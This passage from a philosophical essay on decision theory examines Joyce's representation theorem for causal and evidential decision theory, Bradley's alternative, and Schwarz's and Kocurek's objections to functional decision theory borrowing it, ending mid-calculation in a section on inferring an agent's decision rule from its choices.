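Armendt can now describe the Ks without mentioning causes. He requires you to be indifferent between A given K and A given "A and K". The states "full" and "empty" meet this condition. Once you suppose that the opaque box is full, supposing that you take both boxes doesn't change how good it is to take both. The state "the prediction is right" doesn't meet it. If you suppose that the prediction is right and that you take both boxes, the opaque box is empty and taking both is worth 1,000. If you suppose that the prediction is right and that you take one box, the opaque box is full and taking both would be worth 1,001,000. With a second condition, that the consequences include everything you care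 about, he derives Skyrms's formula. He can therefore answer both of Eells's complaints.

Joyce doubts that Armendt has identified the right states, because it is hard to see how indifference between A given K and A given "A and K" expresses anything about causes. Armendt thinks that such indifference often, but not always, results from beliefs about causal connections. Joyce leaves open whether Armendt's condition is correct.

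Joyce's main objection is to one of Fishburn's axioms, which implies that, for any two incompatible hypotheses, there is something you would rather have under the first than under the second. In Joyce's example, the first hypothesis is that an asteroid destroys all life on earth in the next five minutes, and the second is that we get a thousand years of peace and prosperity. The axiom requires an act that you would prefer on the supposition that the asteroid hits. Joyce calls such acts mitigators, and suggests that there isn't one in this case.

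Armendt admits the axiom is fairly strong. He suggests treating the axioms as describing a larger ranking into which a rational person's preferences should fit. But Joyce thinks this defence fails for mitigators, and he seems right. Adding preferences about things a person has never considered doesn't give us anything good enough to make up for the end of life on earth.

### Two ways of supposing

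Joyce builds his own theorem on Bolker's, which doesn't need mitigators or constant acts. He begins with two kinds of comparison, and derives neither from the other:

- X is at least as likely on the supposition that C as Y is on the supposition that D.
- X is at least as desirable on the supposition that C as Y is on the supposition that D.

The aim is to represent the first kind with a supposition function, which gives the probability of each proposition on the supposition that another is true. We write P(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C. A supposition function has to meet three conditions:

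SUP1 (coherence): for each C, the numbers P(X ‖ C) obey the laws of probability.
SUP2 (certainty): P(C ‖ C) = 1.
SUP3 (regularity): P(X ‖ C) ≥ P(X & C).

SUP3 means that the possibilities in which C is true don't lose any probability when you suppose C. The possibilities in which C is false lose all of theirs, by SUP2. The three conditions don't determine which possibilities gain this probability, and CDT and EDT distribute it differently.

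Here is Newcomb's problem again, with a credence of 0.5 that you will take one box. We suppose that you take both:

| Possibility | Supposing nothing | Supposing both boxes, evidentially | Supposing both boxes, subjunctively |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

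When you suppose something evidentially, you treat it as if you had learned it, using ordinary conditional probability. Here, you remove the first two possibilities and multiply the probabilities of the others by 2 so that they add up to 1.

When you suppose something subjunctively, you ask how things would be if it were true. Lewis's method for this, imaging, moves the probability of each possibility in which you take one box to the most similar possibility in which you take both. Taking the second box too wouldn't change what is in the opaque one, so the 0.495 for "one box, full" moves to "both boxes, full", and the 0.005 for "one box, empty" moves to "both boxes, empty". Both columns satisfy all three conditions.

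Once we have a supposition function, Joyce's formula for value is

V(X ‖ C) = Σ [P(W & X ‖ C) / P(X ‖ C)] · u(W), summing over the fully specified outcomes W.

This is Jeffrey's formula for desirability with the probabilities on the supposition that C in place of the ordinary ones. The number u(W) doesn't depend on C, because supposing something changes how likely you think an outcome is, but not how much you would like it. (As in Savage's theorem, we need an integral instead of a sum when the possibilities are infinitely divisible.)

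Joyce's rule is to choose the act with the highest value on the supposition that you perform it, which is V(A ‖ A). Since P(A ‖ A) is 1, this simplifies to Σ P(W ‖ A) · u(W). If we suppose each act evidentially, we get EDT's usual values, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. If we suppose each act subjunctively, we get

one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

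The credences we started with, the utilities and the formula are the same in both calculations. Only the way of supposing is different.

This formula also removes EDT's other supposed advantage, because Joyce's version of CDT, like Jeffrey's theory, works with any division into states. For instance, we could divide the possibilities by whether an unrelated coin landed heads or tails. On the subjunctive supposition that you take both boxes, each half is worth 501,000, so the average is again 501,000. Some causal theorists, including Lewis, accepted a theory that works only with well-chosen states. Joyce thinks we can avoid this restriction only by using Jeffrey's account of value under each supposition, which is why he says that causal decision theorists need Jeffrey's theory to formulate their own.

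### Joining the suppositions together

Joyce uses the term "C-section" for all of an agent's comparisons on the supposition that C. There is one section for each act, one for every other proposition the theory allows the agent to suppose, and one for supposing nothing. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* gives seven axioms for these sections.

The first three axioms concern single sections. Axiom 1 requires that if you are already certain of C, supposing C changes neither your beliefs nor your preferences. Axiom 2 requires you to be certain of C when you suppose it. Axiom 3 requires each section to meet the usual standards of rationality for beliefs and preferences, so your preferences must satisfy Bolker's axioms, your comparisons of confidence must satisfy de Finetti's axioms and a few technical ones, and the two must fit together. Joyce's extension of Bolker's theorem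 then gives each section exactly one probability function, and desirabilities that are unique apart from their unit and zero point.

These three axioms alone give a separate scale of desirability for each supposition, with no way to compare the scales. An agent could satisfy all three and still have cyclical preferences across suppositions. Choosing between acts requires comparing across suppositions. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you have to compare taking one box, on the supposition that you take one, with taking both boxes, on the supposition that you take both.

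Axiom 4 extends the laws of comparative belief to comparisons between sections. For example, these comparisons must be complete and transitive, and you must be as certain of C on the supposition that C as you are of D on the supposition that D. Joyce uses this to put the probabilities in different sections on the same scale. Suppose we divide the possibilities into a hundred parts that are equally likely on the supposition that you take one box, and into another hundred that are equally likely on the supposition that you take both. Each part of the first division must be as likely as each part of the second. If every part of the first were more likely, the first hundred together would be more likely than the second, although you are certain of both. We can therefore compare any two probabilities by counting parts, and exactly one supposition function fits your comparisons.

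Axiom 5 places similar conditions on preferences between sections, and also requires that a fully specified outcome be equally desirable whatever you suppose. Axiom 6 requires a chain of links between any two sections, so that we can compare their scales. Two sections are linked if something in one ranks strictly between two things in the other. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes and finding the opaque one empty is worth $1,000, which lies between the $0 and the $1,000,000 that you might get by taking one box.

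If the transparent box contained $2,000,000, the worst result of taking both boxes would be better than the best result of taking one, so the two sections wouldn't be linked directly. But both would be linked to the section in which you suppose nothing, as long as you consider both acts possible, because that section includes the results of both. Joyce says that the representation he wants could still exist for an agent who violates Axiom 6, but he considers such cases very odd and rules them out "by fiat".

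We can convert between linked scales in the same way as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where two fixed points are enough. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ have desirabilities 8 and 3 on the supposition that C, and Y₁ and Y₂ have desirabilities 30 and 20 on the supposition that D. Suppose also that you consider X₁ given C exactly as good as Y₁ given D, and X₂ given C exactly as good as Y₂ given D. To put the second scale on the first, we multiply by a and add b, where

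a = (8 − 3) / (30 − 20) = 0.5
b = 8 − 0.5 × 30 = −7.

Something with desirability 26 on the second scale therefore has desirability 6 on the first. Joyce proves that linked sections always have two such pairs of fixed points and that only one conversion works. If two sections aren't directly linked, we convert from one to the next along the chain.

Axiom 7 ensures that the conversion agrees with your beliefs. Imagine you can buy a raffle ticket from either of two shops, and your choice of shop doesn't affect how good it is to win or to lose. If you find "I win or I lose" more desirable on the supposition that you use the first shop than on the supposition that you use the second, you must be more confident of winning on the first supposition.

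If an agent's comparisons satisfy all seven axioms, then some supposition function P and value function V, related by Joyce's formula, match all of those comparisons. P is unique, and V and u are unique apart from their unit and zero point. This uniqueness result is stronger than Bolker's because the axioms cover comparisons of belief.

### One constraint for each theory

To get EDT from this theorem, we add a constraint on how supposing C changes your beliefs. When you suppose C, X must be at least as likely as Y exactly when "X and C" was already at least as likely as "Y and C". (Joyce states a more general version, which also covers C together with a further supposition.) Given the seven axioms, only ordinary conditional probability meets this constraint when C has a positive probability. In Newcomb's problem, "both boxes, empty" starts out 99 times as likely as "both boxes, full". It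 is still 99 times as likely when you suppose evidentially that you take both boxes, but the two are equally likely when you suppose this subjunctively, which violates the constraint.

To get CDT, we instead link your suppositions to your beliefs about what would happen. X must be at least as likely on the supposition that C as Y is on the supposition that D exactly when you are at least as confident that X would be true if C were as that Y would be true if D were. In the example, your credence that the opaque box would be full if you took both boxes is 0.5, so the probability of "full" on the supposition that you take both must also be 0.5. This form of the constraint assumes that, for any C and X, either X would be true if C were, or X would be false if C were. Joyce offers a weaker form for people who doubt this. He also allows causal theorists to add stronger constraints, depending on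 how they understand causation.

EDT still has the simpler constraint. Your ordinary beliefs determine what is likely when you suppose something evidentially, but to suppose something subjunctively you also need beliefs about what would happen if it were true. Joyce reports that Jeffrey made several serious attempts to analyse causal beliefs in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. Joyce thinks no such analysis can work, but doesn't argue for this there. Someone who values a theory with few basic notions may count the simpler constraint in EDT's favour. But both theories use the same seven axioms, so this advantage doesn't depend on which theory has a representation theorem.

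The argument from a missing theorem also applies to EDT. As we saw, Jeffrey's theory can't rank an act above its alternatives once you are certain that you will perform it. Jeffrey replied that we can compare your desirabilities before and after you make up your mind. Joyce accepts this but points out that you still can't compare two acts that you are sure not to perform. If you have decided to take the train, you should still be able to say that the bus would have been better news than walking, perhaps while explaining your decision.

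Joyce solves this by letting the evidential theorist use conditional probabilities that are defined even when the condition has probability zero. Mathematicians have studied such functions, which Joyce calls Rényi–Popper measures. Somebody who has irrevocably decided to take both boxes can still think that taking one would be better news. But Bolker's theorem doesn't cover propositions with probability zero, so this improved version of EDT needs a theorem like Joyce's. If CDT's lack of a theorem had been a good reason to reject it, it would also have been a good reason to reject the improved version of EDT.

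### A neutral theorem

Joyce concludes that in both CDT and EDT, the value of an act is its news value on the supposition that you perform it. The theories differ only in how you suppose this, which he calls "the sole source of their disagreement". Joyce is a causal theorist, but he doesn't claim that his theorem supports CDT over EDT. He needs other arguments for that, such as the argument that an agent who gives up smoking to avoid bad news about a gene gains nothing by doing so.

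We can see how little the theorem settles by adding a third way of supposing, which nobody defends. When you suppose that you perform an act, leave the possibilities in which you perform it as they are, and give all the remaining probability to the best result the act could have. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.995 if you suppose that you take one box, and 0.505 if you suppose that you take both. The acts are worth

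one box: 0.995 × 1,000,000 + 0.005 × 0 = 995,000
both boxes: 0.505 × 1,001,000 + 0.495 × 1,000 = 506,000.

This is wishful thinking, but it satisfies SUP1, SUP2 and SUP3. If we divide each possibility further by endless coin tosses, as we did for Savage and Bolker, an agent who evaluates the two acts this way can also satisfy Joyce's axioms. So the theorem can provide a foundation for a bad decision rule. To show that wishful thinking is irrational, we would have to argue that your beliefs about what an act would lead to, or what it is evidence for, should depend on something other than how pleasant the results would be. Such an argument might also help us choose between evidential and subjunctive supposition, but it would have to come from outside the axioms.

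Joyce also takes the existence of a common theorem to show that EDT and CDT were never competing theories of value. This seems slightly too strong, because the theorem shows only that we can describe both as theories of news value under a supposition. An evidential theorist who thinks that value is just how good something would be to learn doesn't have to accept that a number based on subjunctive supposition measures news. But even this theorist can't use Bolker's theorem against CDT, because the causal theorist can satisfy its axioms too.

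### Comparisons across suppositions

To get this neutrality, Joyce includes comparisons of belief from the start, whereas Ramsey and Savage tried to derive an agent's credences from preferences. His theorem therefore can't explain what credences are in terms of preferences, or show that they should obey the laws of probability because preferences should satisfy certain axioms. As with Gibbard's conditions, Joyce doesn't regard this as a loss. He thinks the attempt to derive credences from preferences was left over from a time when psychologists wanted to study only what they could observe.

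Joyce's agent also needs an enormous number of opinions, because they must be able to compare any two propositions, in both likelihood and desirability, on any two suppositions. Joyce says that we should ultimately drop this requirement, and he defends it only as a condition on how we could extend a rational person's opinions. He praises Bolker's approach for needing just two structural axioms, completeness and atomlessness. Joyce's own theorem adds at least one more, Axiom 6, which is structural because an agent's opinions can have the representation without satisfying it.

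Preferences across suppositions also may not make sense. Bradley (2007), in *A unified Bayesian decision theory*, proves a theorem that does without them, and illustrates the difficulty with judgements of height. From where you are standing, you can compare how high one mountain would look from one valley with how high another would look from a different valley. But comparing a judgement made from the first valley with one made from the second seems to require two points of view at once. Similarly, you can judge from your present point of view whether you would prefer it to be true that if C then X, or that if D then Y. But Joyce's comparisons seem to be between X relative to C and Y relative to D, and "X relative to C" isn't a prospect that you could prefer to another. Bradley allows that we may be able to make such comparisons, but denies that they are preferences.

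This is a fair objection to treating the comparisons as basic. But anyone choosing between two acts has to compare how things would go with each, so it would be surprising if such comparisons made no sense at all. Joyce could reply that we make them from a fixed point too, before performing either act, and that his theorem describes this familiar ability, whether or not we call the result a preference.

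Bradley's agent instead ranks conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip is cancelled", alongside ordinary ones. Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, had already proved a theorem for conditional sentences, in which to prefer one sentence to another is to prefer the news it conveys. In the later theory, he derives both Savage's formula and Jeffrey's from the same axioms. The formulas apply to different prospects. If f₁ to fₙ are states of which exactly one is true, then the value of "if f₁ then g₁, and if f₂ then g₂", and so on, is

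Σ P(fᵢ) · V(fᵢ & gᵢ), summing over the states,

as in Savage's theory, except that the value of a consequence may depend on the state. The value of an ordinary proposition follows Jeffrey's formula. P is unique, and V is unique apart from its scale.

The proof relies on the assumption that Joyce criticised in Bradley's earlier theorem, that any prospect could be made exactly as good as any other by adding some further condition. Bradley admits this assumption is strong, but thinks it only makes the result easier to prove without changing it. Joyce's asteroid example is a problem for this proof too, since no further condition would make the end of life on earth as good as a thousand years of peace.

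In Newcomb's problem, Bradley's theory allows one agent to assign both the evidential and the causal theorist's values to the options. With the credences we have been using, the proposition "I take one box" is worth 990,000 and "I take both boxes" is worth 11,000. The agent also ranks the two rows of the causal theorist's table as conditional prospects. "If the box is full I get $1,000,000, and if it is empty I get nothing" is worth 500,000. "If the box is full I get $1,001,000, and if it is empty I get $1,000" is worth 501,000. The agent therefore prefers one-boxing among the propositions and the two-boxing row among the conditional prospects, without inconsistency. Bradley infers that Savage and Jeffrey gave complementary theories of different kinds of prospect. Neither theory determines whether taking both boxes is more like making a proposition true or more like accepting a list of payoffs.

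## Can functional decision theory borrow a representation theorem?

Joyce's theorem leaves open how you suppose that you perform an act, so it seems to accommodate FDT as well as CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT "borrows" the theorem. In their view, FDT differs from CDT only in the constraints on how agents imagine the results of their options, which Joyce left as "a free parameter". The scenarios a CDT agent imagines must respect causal connections, and an FDT agent's must respect logical connections too. They base this view on the similarity between the two formulas, and don't check Joyce's conditions one by one.

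Soares also developed FDT with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, and their formal account doesn't rely on the claim. Their manuscript *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017; a journal article with the same title appeared as Levinstein and Soares 2020) assumes that the agent has coherent credences and a utility function, introduces FDT's formula on that basis, and never mentions a representation theorem. In the manuscript, they acknowledge that the theory still needs an account of logically impossible suppositions, and of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

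### Two things to suppose

To borrow the theorem, we have to suppose that your decision function outputs an act, as FDT does, instead of supposing that you perform it, as Joyce does. We then have to check that the new supposition still meets conditions SUP1 to SUP3 (coherence, certainty and regularity).

This looks easy in Newcomb's problem, because FDT's suppositions give the same probabilities as evidential ones, which meet all three conditions. In the smoking case, FDT's suppositions agree with subjunctive ones, which also meet the conditions. If every problem were like these two, the theorem would already cover every kind of supposition FDT needs.

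Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that much of the paper fails to distinguish the two suppositions. He argues that if FDT evaluates an act by what would happen if you performed it, then FDT is a special case of CDT as Gibbard, Harper and Joyce understand it, combined with some strange claims about what would happen. Suppose the opaque box is made transparent and you can see that it is empty. FDT would then imply that if you took only that box, you would find a million dollars in it. Schwarz advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop such claims and discuss only what would happen if the function had a certain output. He thinks this is what they mean, but he doubts that Joyce's theorem can then be adapted to FDT.

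### Supposing something impossible

If your decision function outputs "take one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to output "take both boxes". But you have to suppose that it does in order to evaluate taking both boxes.

Mathematicians often suppose impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But they accept everything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. As Schwarz points out, reasoning this way about your function would commit us to saying that if it output "take both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, but would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

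We might instead keep elementary arithmetic fixed and change only what the function outputs. Let M be the axioms of arithmetic, and let "F = both" mean that your function outputs "take both boxes". We then want

P(M ‖ F = both) = 1
P(F = both ‖ F = both) = 1.

But M implies that F = one. A probability function that gives M a probability of 1 must do the same for everything that M implies, so it must give "F = both" a probability of 0. SUP2, however, requires this probability to be 1, as in the second line. We therefore have to give up SUP1, SUP2 or certainty about arithmetic. Schwarz assumes that the agent stays certain of arithmetic and concludes that the function we get by supposing "F = both" is arguably not a probability function.

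Joyce takes his propositions from Bolker's theorem, which makes the problem worse for FDT. A mathematical falsehood is true in no possible world, so if propositions are sets of possible worlds, all mathematical falsehoods are the same proposition, the contradiction. Suppose a traveller's function outputs "train". Then "it outputs 'bus'" and "it outputs 'walk'" are both mathematical falsehoods, and therefore the same proposition, so FDT couldn't rank taking the bus above walking.

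Schwarz also worries about how general the supposition is. We have fairly good models of supposing that a particular event happens at a particular time, but FDT has us suppose something about a function that other people may have used centuries ago. It is also unclear whether we can suppose that the function has a different output in one problem while holding fixed its outputs in other problems. If we can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

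Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks we can't reason about impossible suppositions at all. But to apply Joyce's theorem we need a probability function for each supposition, and so far we have only examples of people reasoning sensibly without one.

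### Supposing an act that probably never happens

Schwarz's other main objection would apply even if the supposition were possible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless you pay her $1,000, and once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that you will pay, in which case it sends you a letter. If you would refuse, the probability that she wrongly predicts you will pay is 0.0009.

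The letter has arrived. CDT and EDT both advise you to pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. FDT tells you to compare these suppositions:

| Your function's output for a letter | Letter, you pay | Letter, you refuse | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Refuse" | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.9991 |

The values are

pay: 1 × (−1,000) = −1,000
refuse: 0.0009 × (−1,000,000) + 0.9991 × 0 = −900

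so FDT advises you to refuse, even though you have the letter in your hand and will lose a million dollars. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1 per cent, FDT would advise you to pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as an example of such a rate, which must be a slip for 0.11.)

You can't refuse to pay unless you get a letter. So on the supposition that your function outputs "refuse", the probability that you actually refuse is only 0.0009, but SUP2 requires the act you are evaluating to have a probability of 1. Schwarz concludes that FDT conflicts with the first two conditions stated in Joyce's theorem: it conflicts with coherence because the supposition is impossible, and with certainty because of cases like this one.

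This affects the calculation too. Joyce's formula for the value of an act divides by the act's probability on the supposition, and we could ignore this division earlier only because the probability was 1. If we apply the full formula to refusing, we get

(0.0009 × (−1,000,000)) / 0.0009 = −1,000,000,

which is much worse than paying. FDT arrives at −900 by including the possibilities in which no letter comes and you don't refuse anything. So in this case FDT doesn't just put different probabilities into Joyce's formula. It uses a different formula.

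### Policies instead of acts

We can try to avoid this by evaluating the policy "refuse if a letter comes" instead of the act of refusing, because you can have this policy even if you never get a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that their preferred version of FDT chooses between policies (functions from observations to acts), but they don't use this to answer the problem about certainty.

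For the repair to work, a policy has to be more than a conditional that is true whenever no letter comes. Suppose that before any letter arrives, you have a credence of 0.5 that you would pay and 0.5 that you would refuse. Your credence that no letter will come is then 0.49955, and "either no letter comes or I pay" is true in all of those possibilities. SUP3 says that they can't lose any probability when you suppose this proposition. But on FDT's supposition that you would pay, a letter is certain to come. We therefore have to treat a policy as a disposition, which you have whether or not a letter comes:

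| Possibility | Supposing nothing | Supposing you would pay | Supposing you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay, letter | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Would refuse, letter | 0.00045 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Would refuse, no letter | 0.49955 | 0 | 0.9991 |

These numbers meet all three conditions, but they are based on your credences *before* the letter arrives. If you are holding the letter and know that you follow FDT, you are almost certain both that a letter came and that you would refuse. By SUP3, you must still be almost certain that a letter came when you suppose that you would refuse, but FDT gives that a probability of 0.0009.

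So Joyce's theorem can describe how an FDT agent ranks policies in advance. However, followers of the three theories hardly disagree about that ranking. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, followers of CDT and EDT would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. The dispute is about whether you should still refuse once the letter has arrived, and a theorem about policies can't settle this unless we add the premise that you should always carry out the policy that was best in advance.

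### Making the supposition possible

Evaluating policies doesn't help with impossible suppositions. Schwarz wonders why FDT needs such suppositions, since you could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. Such an agent could exist, so this supposition is possible even if you are a different kind of agent.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea. Suppose 7 won a raffle. The number 7 couldn't have been even, but the winning number could have been, because a different number could have won. Likewise, "your decision function" can mean the particular function you actually use, or whichever function you use in the possibility we are considering. On the second reading, your decision function could have had a different output, because you could have used a different function. Kocurek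 argues that FDT's usual verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking case don't depend on the first reading, and that most people don't know which function they use.

The two readings coincide for an agent that is certain which function it uses and would stay certain whatever it supposed about the function's output. Kocurek thinks artificial agents that can read their own source code may have this certainty. FDT's developers originally had artificial agents in mind, so the repair may fail for the agents they cared about most.

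The second reading may also change FDT's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss twins who reason in exactly the same way and choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. FDT recommends cooperating, because the same function determines both choices. But the second reading supposes that you had used a different function, and in that case your twin might well have kept hers. A predictor who studied you would have studied the different function, but a twin who came to reason like you independently has no such connection to you. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to apply even to agents on opposite sides of the universe who arrived at the same decision theory separately, and it is hard to see how the second reading could allow this.

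For agents who do have to suppose the impossible, Kocurek discusses theories that add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In an impossible world, a statement and its negation may both be true. This seems to break the laws of probability, because if A and "not A" both have probability 1, their probabilities add up to 2. Kocurek solves this by separating the agent's word "not" from ours. The agent's sentence "not A" may be true in a world where A is true, so both sentences can have probability 1. In our sense of "not", A either is or is not true in that world, so the probability that A is true and the probability that it is not still add up to 1. The supposition therefore gives us a probability function, as SUP1 requires.

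This seems to answer Schwarz's objection about coherence, but it isn't enough to give FDT a version of Joyce's theorem. The agent would need preferences between propositions that are true only in impossible worlds. It would have to decide how welcome it would be to learn that arithmetic is inconsistent, much as Savage's agent has to rank a good six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. We would also need a new defence of the axioms. Averaging, for example, constrains how you rank "A or B", which sounds reasonable when "or" has its usual meaning for you. It is less clear why a rational agent should obey it for combinations of impossible worlds that only the theorist describes. Kocurek admits that we still have to work out which impossibilities are relevant to a given supposition.

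Another approach is to let the agent be uncertain about mathematics. Before it finishes deliberating, an agent may not know what its function outputs, just as you may not know a distant digit of π. It could then use ordinary conditional probability. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some functional decision theorists hope to construct an evidential version of FDT this way, but that nobody has yet defined conditional probabilities that work when the statement about the function is false. An agent that worked out its own output would also give every other output a probability of zero, so ordinary probabilities conditional on those outputs would be undefined. An EDT agent that is certain of its act has the same problem with its other acts.

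### Policies in Savage's framework

We can also construct a repair from Savage's theorem, which doesn't ask the agent to suppose anything. Let the acts be policies. Here are two tables for the blackmail case:

| Policy | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | −1,000 | 0 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | −1,000,000 | 0 |

| Policy | She would recognise a refuser (0.9991) | She would mistake a refuser for a payer (0.0009) |
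|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | 0 | −1,000,000 |

In the first table, paying is better if a letter comes and no worse otherwise, so Savage's formula can't rank refusing above paying. In the second, the formula gives −1,000 for paying and −900 for refusing, as FDT does. An FDT agent will say that only the second table is acceptable, because whether a letter comes depends on your function's output, but whether the blackmailer would make a mistake about a refuser doesn't.

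The states in the second table resemble the dependency hypotheses that Lewis used for CDT. Soares and Levinstein define a version of these for FDT, in which each hypothesis specifies what would happen for every possible output of the agent's algorithm. If a state settles the outcome of every policy, and its probability stays the same whichever output we suppose, then

Σ P(s ‖ F = a) · u(a(s)) = Σ P(s) · u(a(s)), summing over the states s,

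where a(s) is the outcome of policy a in state s. The left-hand side is FDT's value for the policy, and the right-hand side is Savage's expected utility. This copies what Gibbard did for CDT and what we did for EDT, and it has the same limitation. Savage's axioms don't tell us which states are independent of the function's output. We have to get this from the map of logical dependence that FDT takes as given, so we still need to know what would be true if the function had a different output.

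The second table also shows where FDT departs from the usual way of applying Savage's theory. If you would refuse to pay and you get a letter anyway, you know that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Given that event, Savage's definition of conditional preference ranks paying above refusing, since −1,000 is better than −1,000,000. We normally assume that once you learn that an event has happened, you should choose according to your preferences given that event, but FDT still recommends refusing. It therefore also conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle Gustafsson used in his money pumps, which requires you to consider only the options still open. Schwarz wanted to know which of the usual norms of preference FDT rejects, and this seems to be one of them. He relies on the same idea when he complains about the blackmail case that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since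 he is considering only the options still open.

### Two mistakes about theorems

Even if one of these repairs succeeded, the theorem wouldn't be a reason to prefer FDT to its rivals, because Joyce's axioms are also compatible with CDT, EDT and even wishful thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid treating it as one. They use the theorem to argue that FDT belongs to the same family as its rivals, and they argue on other grounds that it is better.

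The lack of a representation theorem doesn't refute FDT, just as it didn't refute CDT when CDT lacked one. Schwarz would like to see a theorem for FDT but considers it optional. He brings up Joyce's theorem mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have it already.

However, FDT is in a worse position than CDT was. Skyrms already had a formula for CDT and lacked only a derivation of it from axioms. FDT's formula is incomplete, because we have no general method for finding the probabilities on an impossible supposition. In Newcomb's problem we can guess what they should be, but in harder cases two people who accept FDT could reach different verdicts without either making an error. This is a serious objection to the present theory, and it would remain even if someone proved that suitable preferences fit FDT's formula for *some* supposition function.

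### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT, that people who follow it get more of what they want, doesn't use a representation theorem. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 in the first when you see the million. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, FDT agents average about $990,000 and agents who would take both boxes average $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they find it strange to call some other theory correct.

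A representation theorem connects one agent's preferences to that agent's own credences and utilities, whereas this argument compares how different agents fare. Schwarz replies that the result depends on which agents we compare. Among people who can already see a million dollars, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. FDT agents do better only if we also count that they see a million dollars more often and get blackmail letters less often.

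Schwarz agrees that this would matter to an engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its whole lifetime. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent with different desires. A CDT agent so proud that it would rather lose a million dollars than give in to a blackmailer will refuse, and blackmailers will leave it alone. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

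Any decision theory does badly if someone sets out to punish its followers, so Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They haven't found a fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz objects that "depends" can mean different things. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Restricting the claim to fair problems therefore brings back the original dispute about which kind of dependence matters.

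In a comment in January 2019, Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is somewhat better to compare the theories' results across many decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He also thinks that selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs is either. Their test, the population average, seems right for someone deciding what kind of agent to build, but the best kind of agent to build might sometimes act irrationally.

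Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse even on average. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to you, a miserable life as a parent is worth 10, and never existing is worth 0. If FDT recommended staying childless, your father would probably have stayed childless too, and you wouldn't exist. If the probability of this is 0.95, staying childless is worth only 0.05 × 100 = 5, so FDT recommends having children. But if you suppose only that *you* are the kind of agent who stays childless, as Schwarz suggested, your father's choice stays the same and you should stay childless. Schwarz's suggestion made FDT's supposition possible, but here it reverses FDT's recommendation, so we can't say how well FDT agents do in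 this case until we know which supposition the theory uses.

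## Can an agent's preferences reveal which decision theory it follows?

When we compared how well the three kinds of agent do, we stipulated which theory each of them follows. With a real agent, we would have to infer this from its behaviour. But an agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as on its decision rule, so agents with different rules can make the same choices if their beliefs also differ. We therefore can't conclude that an agent follows EDT or FDT just because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, or that it follows CDT just because it takes both.

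### One switching point, three theories

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the amount in the transparent box, s, increases each time. The opaque box always contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent values money in proportion to its amount. The agent takes only the opaque box when s is less than $490,000, and takes both boxes when s is more than that.

The agent might follow EDT and think that the predictor is right with probability q, whatever the choice. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + s. These are equal when

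s = 1,000,000 × (2q − 1),

so a switch at $490,000 means that q is 0.745. The agent thinks the predictor is 74.5 per cent accurate.

The agent might instead follow CDT and suspect a trick. It has a credence of 0.5 that a hidden device watches which boxes it takes and then fills the opaque box if it takes one, or empties it if it takes both. The device works 99 per cent of the time. If there is no device, the contents are already fixed, and the agent's credence that the box is full is p. Then

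one box: 0.5 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × p × 1,000,000 = 495,000 + 500,000p
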